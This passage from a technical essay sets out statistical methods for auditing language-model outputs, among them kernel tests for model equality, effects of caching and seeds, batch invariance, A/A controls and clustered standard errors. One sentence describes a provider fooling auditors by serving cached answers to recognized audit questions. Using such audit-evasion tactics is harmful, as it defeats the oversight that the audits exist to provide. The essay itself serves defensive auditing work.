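The squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the squared distance between the average features of the two groups. If the features are the coordinates of the scaled embedding, it equals the cosine energy distance. A universal kernel has features rich enough that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024, *Model Equality Testing*).

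The simplest universal kernel for text is the one-hot kernel, which is 1 if two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Its MMD is Σ(p − q)², the expression in the proof above. The kernel is nearly useless on small samples of long answers, because such samples may contain no two identical answers. Gao and colleagues therefore preferred the Hamming kernel, which counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

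Gao and colleagues designed the test to find out whether companies that sell access to an open model are running the version its developer released. A provider can quantize the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save money, or add a watermark, a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, with 10 samples per snippet and up to 50 tokens per sample. The Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% across the alterations. The following table compares the power of the two kernels on the Wikipedia snippets and on 20 coding problems from the HumanEval benchmark.

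| Task | Kernel | Watermark | 4-bit quantization | 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | One-hot | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Wikipedia | Hamming | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| HumanEval | One-hot | 46% | 77% | 16% |
| HumanEval | Hamming | 99% | 100% | 32% |

On the Wikipedia task, the consistent test, which is certain to detect any difference eventually as the sample grows, detected differences no more often than the 5% expected by chance. It did better on code, perhaps because models repeat themselves more often there. Consistency guarantees detection only as the sample grows without limit, so an auditor with 10 or 20 answers also needs a statistic suited to the change they expect.

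The Hamming kernel is not universal, because it reflects only how often each token appears at each position. A model might output "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid exercise" the other half, then switch to an even split between "avoid aspirin" and "take exercise". Each position still has the same mix of words, so the Hamming MMD is zero. The statin example also paired unchanged parts in a new way.

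To test a prompt edit, the auditor uses answers to the original prompt as the reference sample and answers to the perturbed prompt in place of the provider's sample. Gao and colleagues measured the 77.4% power with 250 answers on each side, pooled over 25 prompts. They found that power rose with the number of prompts, so ten answers to one prompt will give less. The 77.4% figure is for detecting quantization and watermarks, which may alter text differently than a typo or a persona does.

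In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints (a provider's service for one model) running four Llama models, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta released. Providers have since changed their systems and models, so the count is out of date, but the method has become a standard baseline. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt to the provider once and to a trusted copy of the model 100 times. They score each answer by how highly the trusted model ranks its tokens, then check where the provider's score falls among the trusted copy's 100 scores. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely.

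Zhu and colleagues mixed answers from a 4-bit model into those of the original in varying proportions and averaged each test's power over all proportions. Their test had higher average power than the Hamming MMD for Gemma (0.39 against 0.21) and Mistral (0.59 against 0.50), and about the same for Llama (0.64 against 0.63). It needs the original model's token probabilities, so auditors can use it only where they can run that model themselves.

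### Wording, meaning or one named property

A string kernel responds to any change in wording, including changes that no reader would care about. Zhu and colleagues found that the Hamming MMD flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service in every trial. The service dropped the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position. When they put the space back, the rejection rate fell to 21%. A prompt edit that made a model begin its answers with "Sure" would have a similar effect, even if the rest of each answer was unchanged.

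Embeddings largely avoid this problem, because paraphrases usually have similar vectors. But they tend to reflect a text's topic more than its details, and often place "take 5 mg" close to "take 50 mg", or a recommendation close to its negation. DBPA assumes that embeddings preserve meaning, so that pairs of answers which people judge equally similar are equally far apart. A tenfold change in dose can easily violate this assumption.

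A test that compares embeddings can miss a dosage change that is easy to detect by recording the dose. Suppose editing a prompt makes a model recommend 50 mg instead of 5 mg in 30% of its answers. Changing only the dose in an answer leaves its cosine similarity to the original at 0.98, while two independent answers to the original prompt have an average similarity of 0.90 because their wording differs. Changing the dose therefore moves an embedding by √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2, so the mean moves by 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, which adds 0.06² = 0.0036 to the cosine energy distance. With 20 answers per prompt, sampling noise alone contributes about 2 × 0.10/20 = 0.01, so an auditor could easily miss the increase. If the auditor recorded the dose in each answer instead, they would expect no 50 mg answers before the edit and 6 out of 20 after it, and Fisher's test on those counts gives p = 0.02.

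Scoring one named property, such as the dose, whether the answer is correct or whether the model refuses, concentrates the test's power on that property and makes a significant result easy to interpret. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, Gao and colleagues found that the string-based Hamming test almost always flagged the endpoints of two providers, Fireworks and Groq. The model solved 67% of the problems when they ran it themselves at full precision, 68% on Fireworks and 26% on Groq. Only these accuracy scores showed which provider's change would matter to a programmer.

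The disadvantage is that the auditor has to know in advance what to look for. An auditor who scores only refusals will miss a wrong dose. To catch more kinds of change, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, measure many properties of each text, including emotional tone, sentiment and variety of vocabulary. They compare one property at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, not just averages. Testing many properties raises the chance of a false alarm, so they apply a stricter cut-off to each. They also explore using this approach to detect hidden instructions that shift the overall sentiment of a model's replies while each reply looks normal.

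The choice among these options can change whether a result is significant. Rauba and colleagues repeated the persona experiment with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words or word sequences two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order. BLEU combines sequences of several lengths. The table lists the personas with significant results. The ada-002 row shows the GPT-3.5 results from the main experiment.

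| Similarity measure | Medical personas | Other personas |
|---|---|---|
| ada-002 embedding | none | robot, reviewer, child |
| BLEU | nurse | comedian, robot, child |
| ROUGE-1 | nurse, practitioner | comedian, robot, child |
| ROUGE-2 | nurse, supervisor | comedian, child |
| ROUGE-L | none | child |

The comedian persona has one of the largest effects under BLEU (0.65) but is not significant with ada-002, while the reviewer is significant only with ada-002. Rauba and colleagues advise against BLEU and ROUGE because they compare words instead of meanings. They also describe both as highly sensitive to small changes, though this does not fit ROUGE-L, under which only one persona was significant. All eight were significant with the three other embeddings discussed earlier, so an auditor who chose the similarity measure after seeing the results could report almost any level of robustness.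 Auditors should therefore choose the measure in advance.

When a test does not reject, the auditor can conclude only that this statistic did not reveal a change in this sample. In a clinical example from the companion paper, Rauba and colleagues replaced words in a patient's notes with near-synonyms, found no significant effect for any of the five highest-scoring words, and concluded that their method "confirms the LLM's stability". They showed only that replacing those words did not detectably move the mean ada-002 embedding of the model's answers. That could be true even if some of the answers now recommended a different dose.

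## When repeated answers can be treated as interchangeable

The test statistic determines which changes a permutation test can detect, but whether the p-value is correct depends on how the auditor collected the answers.

### Why every relabeling is equally likely

The p-value of a permutation test rests on a short argument:

1. The answers to one prompt are independent draws from its output distribution.
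2. The model, the settings and the serving system are the same for both prompts.
3. Under the null hypothesis the two prompts have the same output distribution, so all 2k answers are independent draws from a single distribution. Their joint probability is the product p(y₁) × p(y₂) × … × p(y₂ₖ). Reordering the factors doesn't change a product, so the answers are exchangeable.
4. Given the pooled answers, every way of labeling k of them "original" is therefore equally likely. The real labeling is a random pick from all of these, and the chance that its statistic lands in the top 5% is at most 5%.

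The test is valid if the answers are independent and the system stays constant, both of which are empirical assumptions. The test does not require strict independence, however. Suppose a provider runs two versions of a model and assigns each customer to one at random. The auditor's answers then depend on one another because they all come from the same version, but their order still makes no difference, so the test remains valid. The test fails when something other than the edit makes the answers to one prompt resemble each other more than they resemble the answers to the other prompt.

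### Copies instead of replicates

A service may answer a repeated prompt from a cache of stored replies. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a dishonest version, in which a provider recognizes an auditor's standard questions and returns cached answers from the advertised model, while answering everyone else with a cheaper model.

Caching can also invalidate a permutation test, even when the provider doesn't intend to deceive the auditor. Suppose a model answers "yes" 90% of the time and "no" otherwise to both the original and the edited prompt, but the service computes one answer per prompt and returns it 20 times. The two stored answers differ with probability 0.18. When they do, the auditor sees 20 "yes" answers to one prompt and 20 "no" answers to the other, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 1 in 69 billion. The false alarm rate is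 18%, the same as if the auditor had sent each prompt once and treated any difference as an effect of the edit.

A fixed seed, the number that starts the sequence of random draws, has the same effect. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found that when a provider and a verifier used the same seed, over 98% of their tokens matched. The sample code in vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, a documentation page for a program that serves open models, sets the temperature to 0.7 and the seed to 42, in a mode that removes the influence of server load. An auditor who sent that request 20 times would get 20 copies of one answer, so each replicate needs its own seed. (Giving both prompts the same list of seeds is coupled sampling, a separate technique that calls for a paired test.)

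Copies are easy to spot among long answers, since independent ones rarely match word for word. Copied yes/no answers look normal because independent ones often match too, so an auditor should first check the service with a prompt that produces long replies.

### A model that changes between batches

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) measured how often hosted models change. They sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints run by ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. They flagged a change when these probabilities shifted far more than usual for that endpoint.

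They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate was 2.2 at Fireworks and zero at OpenAI. At the average rate, a change would fall between two batches sent a day apart about 0.2% of the time, and between batches sent a month apart about 7% of the time. The strict threshold probably missed smaller changes. But no provider confirmed any of the 37, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly.

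A change that falls between the batches can cause many false rejections. Suppose the rate of "yes" drops from 90% to 65% for both prompts after the auditor has collected the original answers. Fisher's test on two batches of 20 will then reject about 36% of the time, although the edit has no effect. This equals the power calculated earlier for a real effect of the same size, but here every rejection wrongly attributes the drop to the edit.

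Some researchers guard against this by working quickly and keeping records. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with language models, compared methods using runs from the same day and froze the model version where the provider allowed it. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026) made all its calls within about three minutes on September 1, 2026, logged the model identifier in each response, and recorded the undisclosed default settings as unknown. A provider can still change the software or hardware behind a model without changing its identifier.

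### Different software and shared servers

Comparing new answers from a hosted service with old ones from a local copy of the same model is risky even at temperature zero, though it might save an auditor money. Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services and to their own copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and the outputs never matched exactly.

They also conclude that different inference software, the programs that run a model, can by itself trigger the Hamming test for model equality, because the test statistic can be large even for Together.ai, a provider they consider reputable. But they did not vary the software while holding everything else fixed, so the provider may have differed in some other way, such as numerical precision. They call such results false, which is right if the question is whether the provider serves the advertised model. The output distributions may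 still have differed, and an auditor who had also edited the prompt could not have separated the effect of the edit from that of the provider.

Even when both prompts go to the same service, other customers' requests can influence the answers. Those requests affect the batch size, which affects rounding. Some models also send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and Karvonen and colleagues point out that the choice of expert can depend on the other requests in the batch. An auditor who sends the original prompts one at a time and the perturbed prompts in a burst of 20 is therefore comparing load conditions as well as prompts.

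Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, isolated the effect of how a server groups requests by varying only the grouping and keeping the prompt, the model and a temperature of zero fixed. In tests on three small models, labels such as "refused" or "complied" changed in 0.51% of cases on safety prompts. Kadadekar then read 63 suspected changes and judged only 17 to be genuine. Most of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the automatic scorer misread. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

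To find the cause, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, using two versions of the vLLM software. One used standard kernels, the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and the other used batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Labels changed in 22 of the 55 cases with standard kernels and in none with batch-invariant kernels. If the two versions were equally prone to changes and the cases were independent, all 22 changes would occur with the same version about once in two million times.

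This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes on that software and hardware. But 22 out of 55 is not the rate for ordinary prompts, because Kadadekar chose cases that had already proved unstable.

At ordinary temperatures, random sampling usually adds far more variation than batching does. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities across several GPUs and batch sizes. It found that numerical variation was negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Numerical variation therefore most affects questions where the model splits its probability between different answers.

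### Temperature zero

At temperature zero, with batch-invariant kernels and fixed hardware, each prompt has exactly one answer. If the original and perturbed versions of a prompt have different answers, the null hypothesis is false for that prompt, and the auditor can show this with one answer to each version, without a test. Twenty replicates of each would again give a p-value of 1 in 69 billion for a yes/no question, though this time the rejection would be correct.

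One pair of answers can't show whether this kind of edit matters in general. The auditor needs a sample of prompts, with the prompt rather than the answer as the unit of analysis. Suppose spelling mistakes change the answer for 12 of 60 patients, 10 from yes to no and 2 from no to yes. If the mistakes were equally likely to push the answer either way, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 2 × (1 + 12 + 66)/4,096 ≈ 0.04. The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, which may not hold if they all share one paraphrase.

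At a temperature of zero, the audit also detects only edits that change the model's most likely answer. An edit that lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 65% has no effect on the output, while one that lowers it from 51% to 49% changes the answer to "no".

Miller, whom *GYROval* (2026) cites, warns that lowering the temperature may only move variance from repeated answers to the same question into the differences between questions. Replicates can reduce the first kind of variance but not the second. Suppose the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true/false questions. These probabilities have a variance of 1/12. At temperature zero, each becomes 0 or 1, and the variance rises to 1/4. An auditor would therefore need three times as many questions at temperature zero to get the same precision as at temperature 1 with many replicates per question.

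Most hosted services are only nearly deterministic at temperature zero. Thinking Machines sent a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 different completions. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical.

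Replicates on such a service measure how often the server's load changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs. They don't measure the model's uncertainty, so 8 in 1,000 is not the probability that the model assigns to "New York City". Twenty identical answers collected in light traffic may also fail to predict the answers in heavy traffic. An auditor can still compare two prompts by mixing their requests over the same period, but the result applies to the service under that period's traffic.

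Auditors who run an open model themselves can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model down. vLLM has a batch-invariant mode for this purpose, which is still in beta. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for the rival program SGLang.

### Why 190 similarities are not 190 observations

The worked case for DBPA showed that shuffling similarities instead of whole answers can make a p-value far too small. Twenty answers to one prompt give 20 × 19/2 = 190 similarities. Each similarity shares an answer with 36 of the others, and a single unusual answer lowers 19 of them.

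Suppose the similarity is 1 if two answers agree and 0 if they don't. If answer A agrees with B, and B agrees with C, then A must agree with C. Shuffling the similarities can break this rule and give combinations that no set of answers could produce.

Treating the similarities as independent also exaggerates their precision. If a model answers "yes" 90% of the time, two answers agree with probability 0.82. For 190 independent similarities, the standard error of the share that agree would be √(0.82 × 0.18/190) ≈ 0.028. But two similarities that share an answer have a covariance of 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.0576, and each similarity shares an answer with 36 others. The correct standard error is √((0.82 × 0.18 + 36 × 0.0576)/190) ≈ 0.108, almost four times as large. The 190 similarities are as informative as about 13 independent ones.

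Shuffling whole answers solves both problems, because the auditor recomputes the similarities after each shuffle and their dependence stays intact.

### How small a p-value can be

With k answers per prompt, there are C(2k, k) ways to split the pooled 2k answers into two groups of k. If swapping the two groups doesn't change the statistic, at least two splits always tie for the most extreme value.

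| Answers per prompt | Possible splits | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 |

A statistic that treats the original and perturbed prompts differently can halve the smallest possible p-value, to exactly 0.05 for three answers per prompt. Only more answers can lower it further.

The number of random shuffles, B, also limits how small the p-value can be under DBPA's formula, (1 + count)/(1 + B), which never gives zero. Chauvin and colleagues and Cai and colleagues instead define the p-value as count/B, which can be zero. Rauba and colleagues cite Phipson and Smyth's 2010 paper *Permutation p-values should never be zero* on this point.

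The difference is negligible with 1,000 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.05, as in the experiments by Cai and colleagues, but it matters when the cut-off is strict and the shuffles are few. With 100 shuffles and a cut-off of 0.001, a test that uses count/B rejects the null hypothesis whenever no shuffle reaches the observed value. When the null hypothesis is true, this happens with probability up to 1/101, about ten times the intended rate.

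### Sending the prompts in random order

The best protection against drift and changing load is to send the requests for the two prompts in random order. The auditor shuffles all 40 requests and keeps the settings and the number of requests sent at a time constant. If the model is updated halfway through, each prompt will get roughly half its answers from each version.

Randomizing the order also keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5% even though the model changed. If the edit has no effect on either version of the model, each request would have had the same chance of each answer under the other label, and the auditor assigned those labels at random.

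Strict alternation between the prompts is less safe, because a service that alternates between two servers could send every original prompt to one and every perturbed prompt to the other. An auditor who instead sends the prompts in pairs, with a random order within each pair, should swap labels only within pairs when computing the p-value.

A random order does not help with a cache or a fixed seed, because the copies stay attached to their prompts.

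### Testing a prompt against itself

In an A/A control, the auditor collects two batches of answers to the original prompt and runs the whole analysis as if one batch came from an edited prompt. The null hypothesis should be true here, so frequent rejections indicate a fault in the procedure.

A single non-significant A/A test is weak evidence that repeated answers are interchangeable. If they are, 100 independent tests at the 0.05 level should produce at most about 5 rejections on average, and 11 or more only about 1% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 such tests on each of five models to learn how their statistic behaves when nothing has changed.

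An A/A control compares two batches of answers to the same unperturbed inputs. The auditor must collect the second batch in the same way and at the same point in the schedule as the perturbed answers. Randomly splitting one stored batch doesn't work, because it spreads any effect of time or load across both halves and so hides it. The control can also miss caching, since both batches may contain the same stored answer. They then match exactly, and the test never rejects.

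In *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, Kaplan (2026) included an A/A control in a study of techniques that make models cheaper to run. An unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered each of 220 prompts twice at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 5 rated every answer from 1 to 7 with the condition hidden.

The second answers scored 0.05 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from −0.18 to +0.08, which includes zero as expected. The differences across the 220 prompts had a standard deviation of 0.94, so the margin of error is about 1.96 × 0.94/√220 ≈ 0.12. When the judge rated the same text twice, the standard deviation per rating was only 0.26. Most of the noise therefore came from variation in the model's answers, and using more prompts would reduce the margin of error far more than finding a better judge.

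Because the two answers are exchangeable, the expected difference is zero for any judge, however biased. Passing the control therefore doesn't show that a judge is accurate, since even one that overlooked every factual error would pass.

Kaplan therefore added a second control, speculative decoding, which tests more of the software. A small model proposes tokens, and the full model accepts or rejects them under a rule that leaves the output distribution unchanged, apart from rounding. During development, this control exposed two defects that would otherwise have looked like differences in quality. In the final study, it gave +0.05 for Qwen (interval −0.06 to +0.16) and −0.14 for a Llama model (interval −0.27 to −0.01, which excludes zero).

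That could be chance, since four independent checks (two controls on two models) would produce at least one false alarm about 19% of the time. But on hard problems the speculative answers were also longer, averaging 1,185 tokens against 874, which makes a real fault more likely. Kaplan attributes the result to this implementation on this model but did not find the cause.

An auditor of prompt edits can build a similar control by running the editing script with an edit that should leave the prompt unchanged. Unlike sending the original prompt twice, this control may reveal that the script adds a stray space or applies a different chat template.

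## Which observations count as independent when many prompts are tested

The tests described so far compare two versions of a single prompt. Most audits apply one kind of edit to many prompts, because a result for one patient's question may not hold for another's. Suppose the auditor of the medical assistant adds spelling mistakes to 100 patients' questions and collects 20 answers to each version of each question, or 2,000 answers to the original questions and 2,000 to the misspelled ones. Answers to the same question are usually much more alike than answers to different questions, so each set of 2,000 gives the auditor less information than 2,000 independent answers would.

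The unit of analysis is the thing whose repetitions a test treats as independent. An audit of many prompts has three sources of variation, and each could supply the unit:

- Replicates vary because the software samples each answer at random.
- Questions vary because some are harder than others, and because an edit may affect some more than others.
- Wordings vary because two phrasings of the same request can shift the answers in different directions.

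The right unit depends on how broadly the result is meant to apply. Replicates are enough for a claim about one exact prompt. A claim about spelling mistakes in patients' questions needs a sample of questions. If every question is placed inside the same written instruction, the claim also needs a sample of wordings of that instruction. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, advises researchers to define the unit in advance and uses the term pseudoreplication for treating dependent observations as independent.

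### Where more replicates stop helping

Suppose the auditor scores every answer 0 or 1 and averages the scores over n questions with k replicates each. If the questions are an independent sample, the variance of that average is

σ²(between)/n + σ²(within)/(nk).

The between-question variance measures how much the questions' true rates differ. The within-question variance is the variance among replicates of one question, averaged over the questions. More replicates per question shrink only the within-question term. Miller (2024) applied this standard formula to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. In Miller's example from the previous section, where true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6.

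An audit of an edit measures how much the edit changes the score. For each question, the auditor subtracts the average score for the original prompt from the average for the perturbed prompt, then averages these differences across questions. The formula still holds, but the between-question variance is now the variance of the edit's effect across questions, and the within-question variance is the sum of the two prompts' within-question variances. The last column below assumes that the effects have a standard deviation of 10 points and that both prompts are as noisy as in Miller's case. All the figures are for 100 questions.

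| Replicates per prompt | Standard error of the average score | Standard error of the edit's average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 points | 5.9 points |
| 2 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 2.9 | 1.0 |

Replicates beyond the fifth make the estimate of the average score only slightly more precise. Many more are useful when the auditor measures the effect of a perturbation, because subtracting each prompt's original score from its perturbed score removes the differences in difficulty between prompts. In this example, sampling noise remains the larger of the two terms until k reaches about 33.

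More questions would still be better. If the auditor can collect 2,000 answers per prompt version, the second term is σ²(within)/2,000 however the answers are divided among questions, so one answer to each of 2,000 questions gives the smallest variance. With that design, the standard errors would be 1.1 points for the score and 1.3 for the effect.

This assumes that new questions cost nothing. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. If a new question costs c(q) and each run costs c(a), the best number of runs per question is √(σ²(within) × c(q) / (σ²(between) × c(a))). On the paper's coding benchmark, the within-question variance was about 0.28 times the between-question variance, so five runs per question would be best if a new question cost about 88 times as much as a run.

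### Counting 2,000 answers as 2,000 observations

An auditor who treats all 2,000 answers as independent, ignoring which question each one belongs to, would calculate a standard error of √(0.25/2,000), or 1.1 points, for the average score. The correct figure from the table is 3.0 points, so the auditor's 95% interval would contain the true value only about 53% of the time.

The size of the error depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the total variance that lies between questions. With k answers per question, pooling understates the variance by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, called the design effect. Here ρ is 1/3 and the factor is 7.3, so the 2,000 answers give about as much precision as 273 independent ones.

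Clustered standard errors correct for this. The auditor takes each answer's deviation from the overall average and adds up the deviations within each question. The standard error is the square root of the sum of the squares of these totals, divided by the total number of answers. If all the answers to a hard question fall below the average, adding their deviations before squaring gives a larger standard error than squaring each one separately. When every question has the same number of replicates, the auditor can get almost exactly the same result more easily by averaging the replicates for each question and treating the 100 averages as the data.

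The same correction applies to questions that come in groups. Miller computed naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error barely changed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations in which clustered standard errors were 1.4 to 2.1 times the naive ones, depending on the size of the groups and how strongly the questions within them were correlated.

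Pooling can also make an edit appear to have an average effect when it has none. Suppose spelling mistakes raise the probability of "yes" from 50% to 70% on half of all such questions and lower it to 30% on the other half, so the average effect is zero. An auditor who draws 100 questions at random and compares the pooled answers would report a significant average effect 22% of the time with 20 replicates per prompt, and 51% of the time with 100. More replicates make this worse because they shrink the calculated standard error but not the variation due to which questions were drawn.

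In this example the edit does change the answers to every question, so the auditor must be clear about which null hypothesis they are testing. Shuffling the answers within each question tests whether the edit changes anything on these 100 questions. To test for an average effect on questions of this kind, the auditor has to keep each question's answers together and flip the sign of that question's difference as a whole.

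The width of the interval also depends on whether the result is meant to cover only the questions tested or all questions like them. *New Report*, published in 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider population they represent. Differences between questions are not a source of error for benchmark accuracy. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent LeetCode programming problems and found that the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems and about twice as wide as it should be for those 99.

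### How much replicates have helped in practice

Miller's paper offered formulas but little data on how much of the variance comes from sampling noise. Later measurements seem at first to disagree. Zhou and colleagues calculate that even unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by 23% at most. About 80% of the problems were either passed in all five runs or failed in all five, so there was little sampling noise to average away. They used a temperature of 0.3 for most models and expect more noise at higher temperatures.

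Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that sampling noise usually exceeds question noise when pairs of models are compared on the same questions. Models of similar ability tend to fail on the same questions, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison. Pairing reduced this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers reduced it to between 2 and 4.

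An audit of a prompt edit compares a model with itself, so it should resemble Wang's case more than Zhou's, but only if the edit affects most questions similarly. Wang measured only whether answers were correct.

In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalyzed studies of the brands that models recommend and found that no fixed number of runs per prompt suits every audit. Żatuchin measured reliability as the share of the variance in averaged answers that reflects real differences between prompts. With five runs per prompt, reliability was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27 (interval 0.00 to 0.52) across five versions of one question about gifts. Sampling noise hides the differences between versions of one question because their answers differ much less than answers to different questions, which one or two runs are enough to distinguish. The paper's first version recommended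 standard numbers of runs, but Żatuchin withdrew them because the underlying figures had come from a synthetic data generator. In the corrected version, Żatuchin recommends running a pilot and, for a reliability of 0.8, setting the number of runs per prompt to four times the ratio of the sampling variance to the variance between prompts.

Software now handles much of the calculation. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that computes intervals by resampling whole questions with all their replicates. The UK AI Security Institute has built HiBayES, a framework that models repetitions within questions and questions within subject areas. Mixed models, which estimate each source of variance separately, also account for this grouping but are easy to misspecify. Mandujano Reyes first fitted one with a term for each subject area but none for each question, and the standard error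 for the difference between two language models was 1.57 points. Adding the missing term reduced it to 1.30 because the analysis then accounted for the language models having answered the same questions.

Some alignment researchers also use the stricter unit. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) collected 50 answers to each of eight standard questions and treated the prompt as the unit of inference, so the 400 answers count as eight observations.

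### One wording shared by every question

Averaging over questions does not remove the effect of a wording that all of them share. With n questions, m wordings of the shared instruction and k replicates of every combination, the variance of the average is

σ²(questions)/n + σ²(wordings)/m + σ²(questions × wordings)/(nm) + σ²(replicates)/(nmk).

The third term covers wordings that help on some questions and hurt on others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer version that also covers the models used as judges.

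In the earlier table, 100 questions with 20 replicates gave a standard error of 1.6 points for the edit's average effect. Suppose that effect also varies between wordings of the instruction, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the auditor uses only one wording, the true standard error is 3.4 points, and 10,000 questions would reduce it only to 3.0. Ten wordings with two replicates each would require the same number of responses as one wording with 20, and would reduce the standard error to 1.9 if we ignore the third term. In Messing's simulations, intervals that omit the second term contain the true value less and less often as the number of questions grows.

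How much wording matters depends on the task. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing attributed about 80% of the variance of the average score to differences between questions and only 2.7% to all the prompt terms together. On a safety benchmark, the choice of judge was the largest source of variance. For creative tasks, *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found that the prompting strategy explained 36% of the variance in originality and repeated sampling only 11%. Yet for fluency, the number of ideas produced, repeated sampling explained 34%. An auditor may therefore need a different design for each property scored.

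Messing also compared ways to allocate a limited number of model calls on MMLU. A plan guided by a pilot added new questions until the pool of 170 ran out, then added new wordings. Asking each question three times in one wording gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as this plan's. When more calls were available, the plan's error was about half that of using every question in only one wording.

### Fifty shoppers reading the same sentences

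Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show how badly a test can fail when it uses the wrong unit of observation. They studied generative surveys, in which a company asks simulated customers which of two messages they prefer. A language model plays each customer from a short profile of age, gender, occupation, income and marital status. The model reads a sentence attributed to another customer, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answers yes or no when asked if it would be interested in the product.

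A Mistral model generated the profiles of 100 shoppers, along with 50 paraphrases of the sneaker sentence and 25 of a similar sentence about boots. Ten models from the Mistral 3 and Qwen 3 families then each received every combination 20 times at a temperature of 1, for a total of 150,000 requests per model.

To measure false alarms, they split the 50 sneaker paraphrases in half and treated the halves as two rival messages. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant preference is a false alarm. They repeatedly drew a sample of shoppers, paraphrases and replicates and applied the sign test to it. This test counts how many shoppers said yes more often to the first message and checks whether a fair coin could plausibly give that count.

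With 50 shoppers, the sign test gave false alarms in roughly 50% to 70% of samples for most models, instead of 5%. With 10 shoppers, the rate was mostly 20% to 30%. The test treats the shoppers as independent, but they all read the same sentences. If one set happens to contain the more appealing phrasings, nearly all the shoppers favor it, and adding more shoppers makes this chance difference look more convincing.

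Helm and Priebe therefore made the paraphrase the unit. Their test has four steps:

1. Pair each paraphrase of message A with one of message B.
2. For each pair, average the difference in the rate of yes over all shoppers and replicates.
3. Average these differences over the pairs to get the test statistic.
4. Flip the signs of the pair differences at random many times. The p-value is the share of flips for which the statistic is at least as large in absolute value as the observed one.

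This test's false alarm rate was between 0% and 8% for every model and sample size they tried. They then measured its power by comparing sneakers with boots. The table gives the results for 50 shoppers, alongside the sign test's false alarm rate.

| Model | Sign test: false alarms, 5 paraphrases × 5 replicates | New test: power, 5 × 5 | New test: power, 5 × 20 | New test: power, 20 × 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
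| Mistral 3B | 54% | 10% | 11% | 35% |
| Mistral 8B | 65% | 16% | 16% | 67% |
| Mistral 14B | 59% | 49% | 49% | 100% |
| Mistral Large | 44% | 17% | 17% | 57% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 1.7B | 59% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Qwen 4B | 35% | 3% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen 8B | 71% | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Qwen 14B | 68% | 66% | 67% | 100% |
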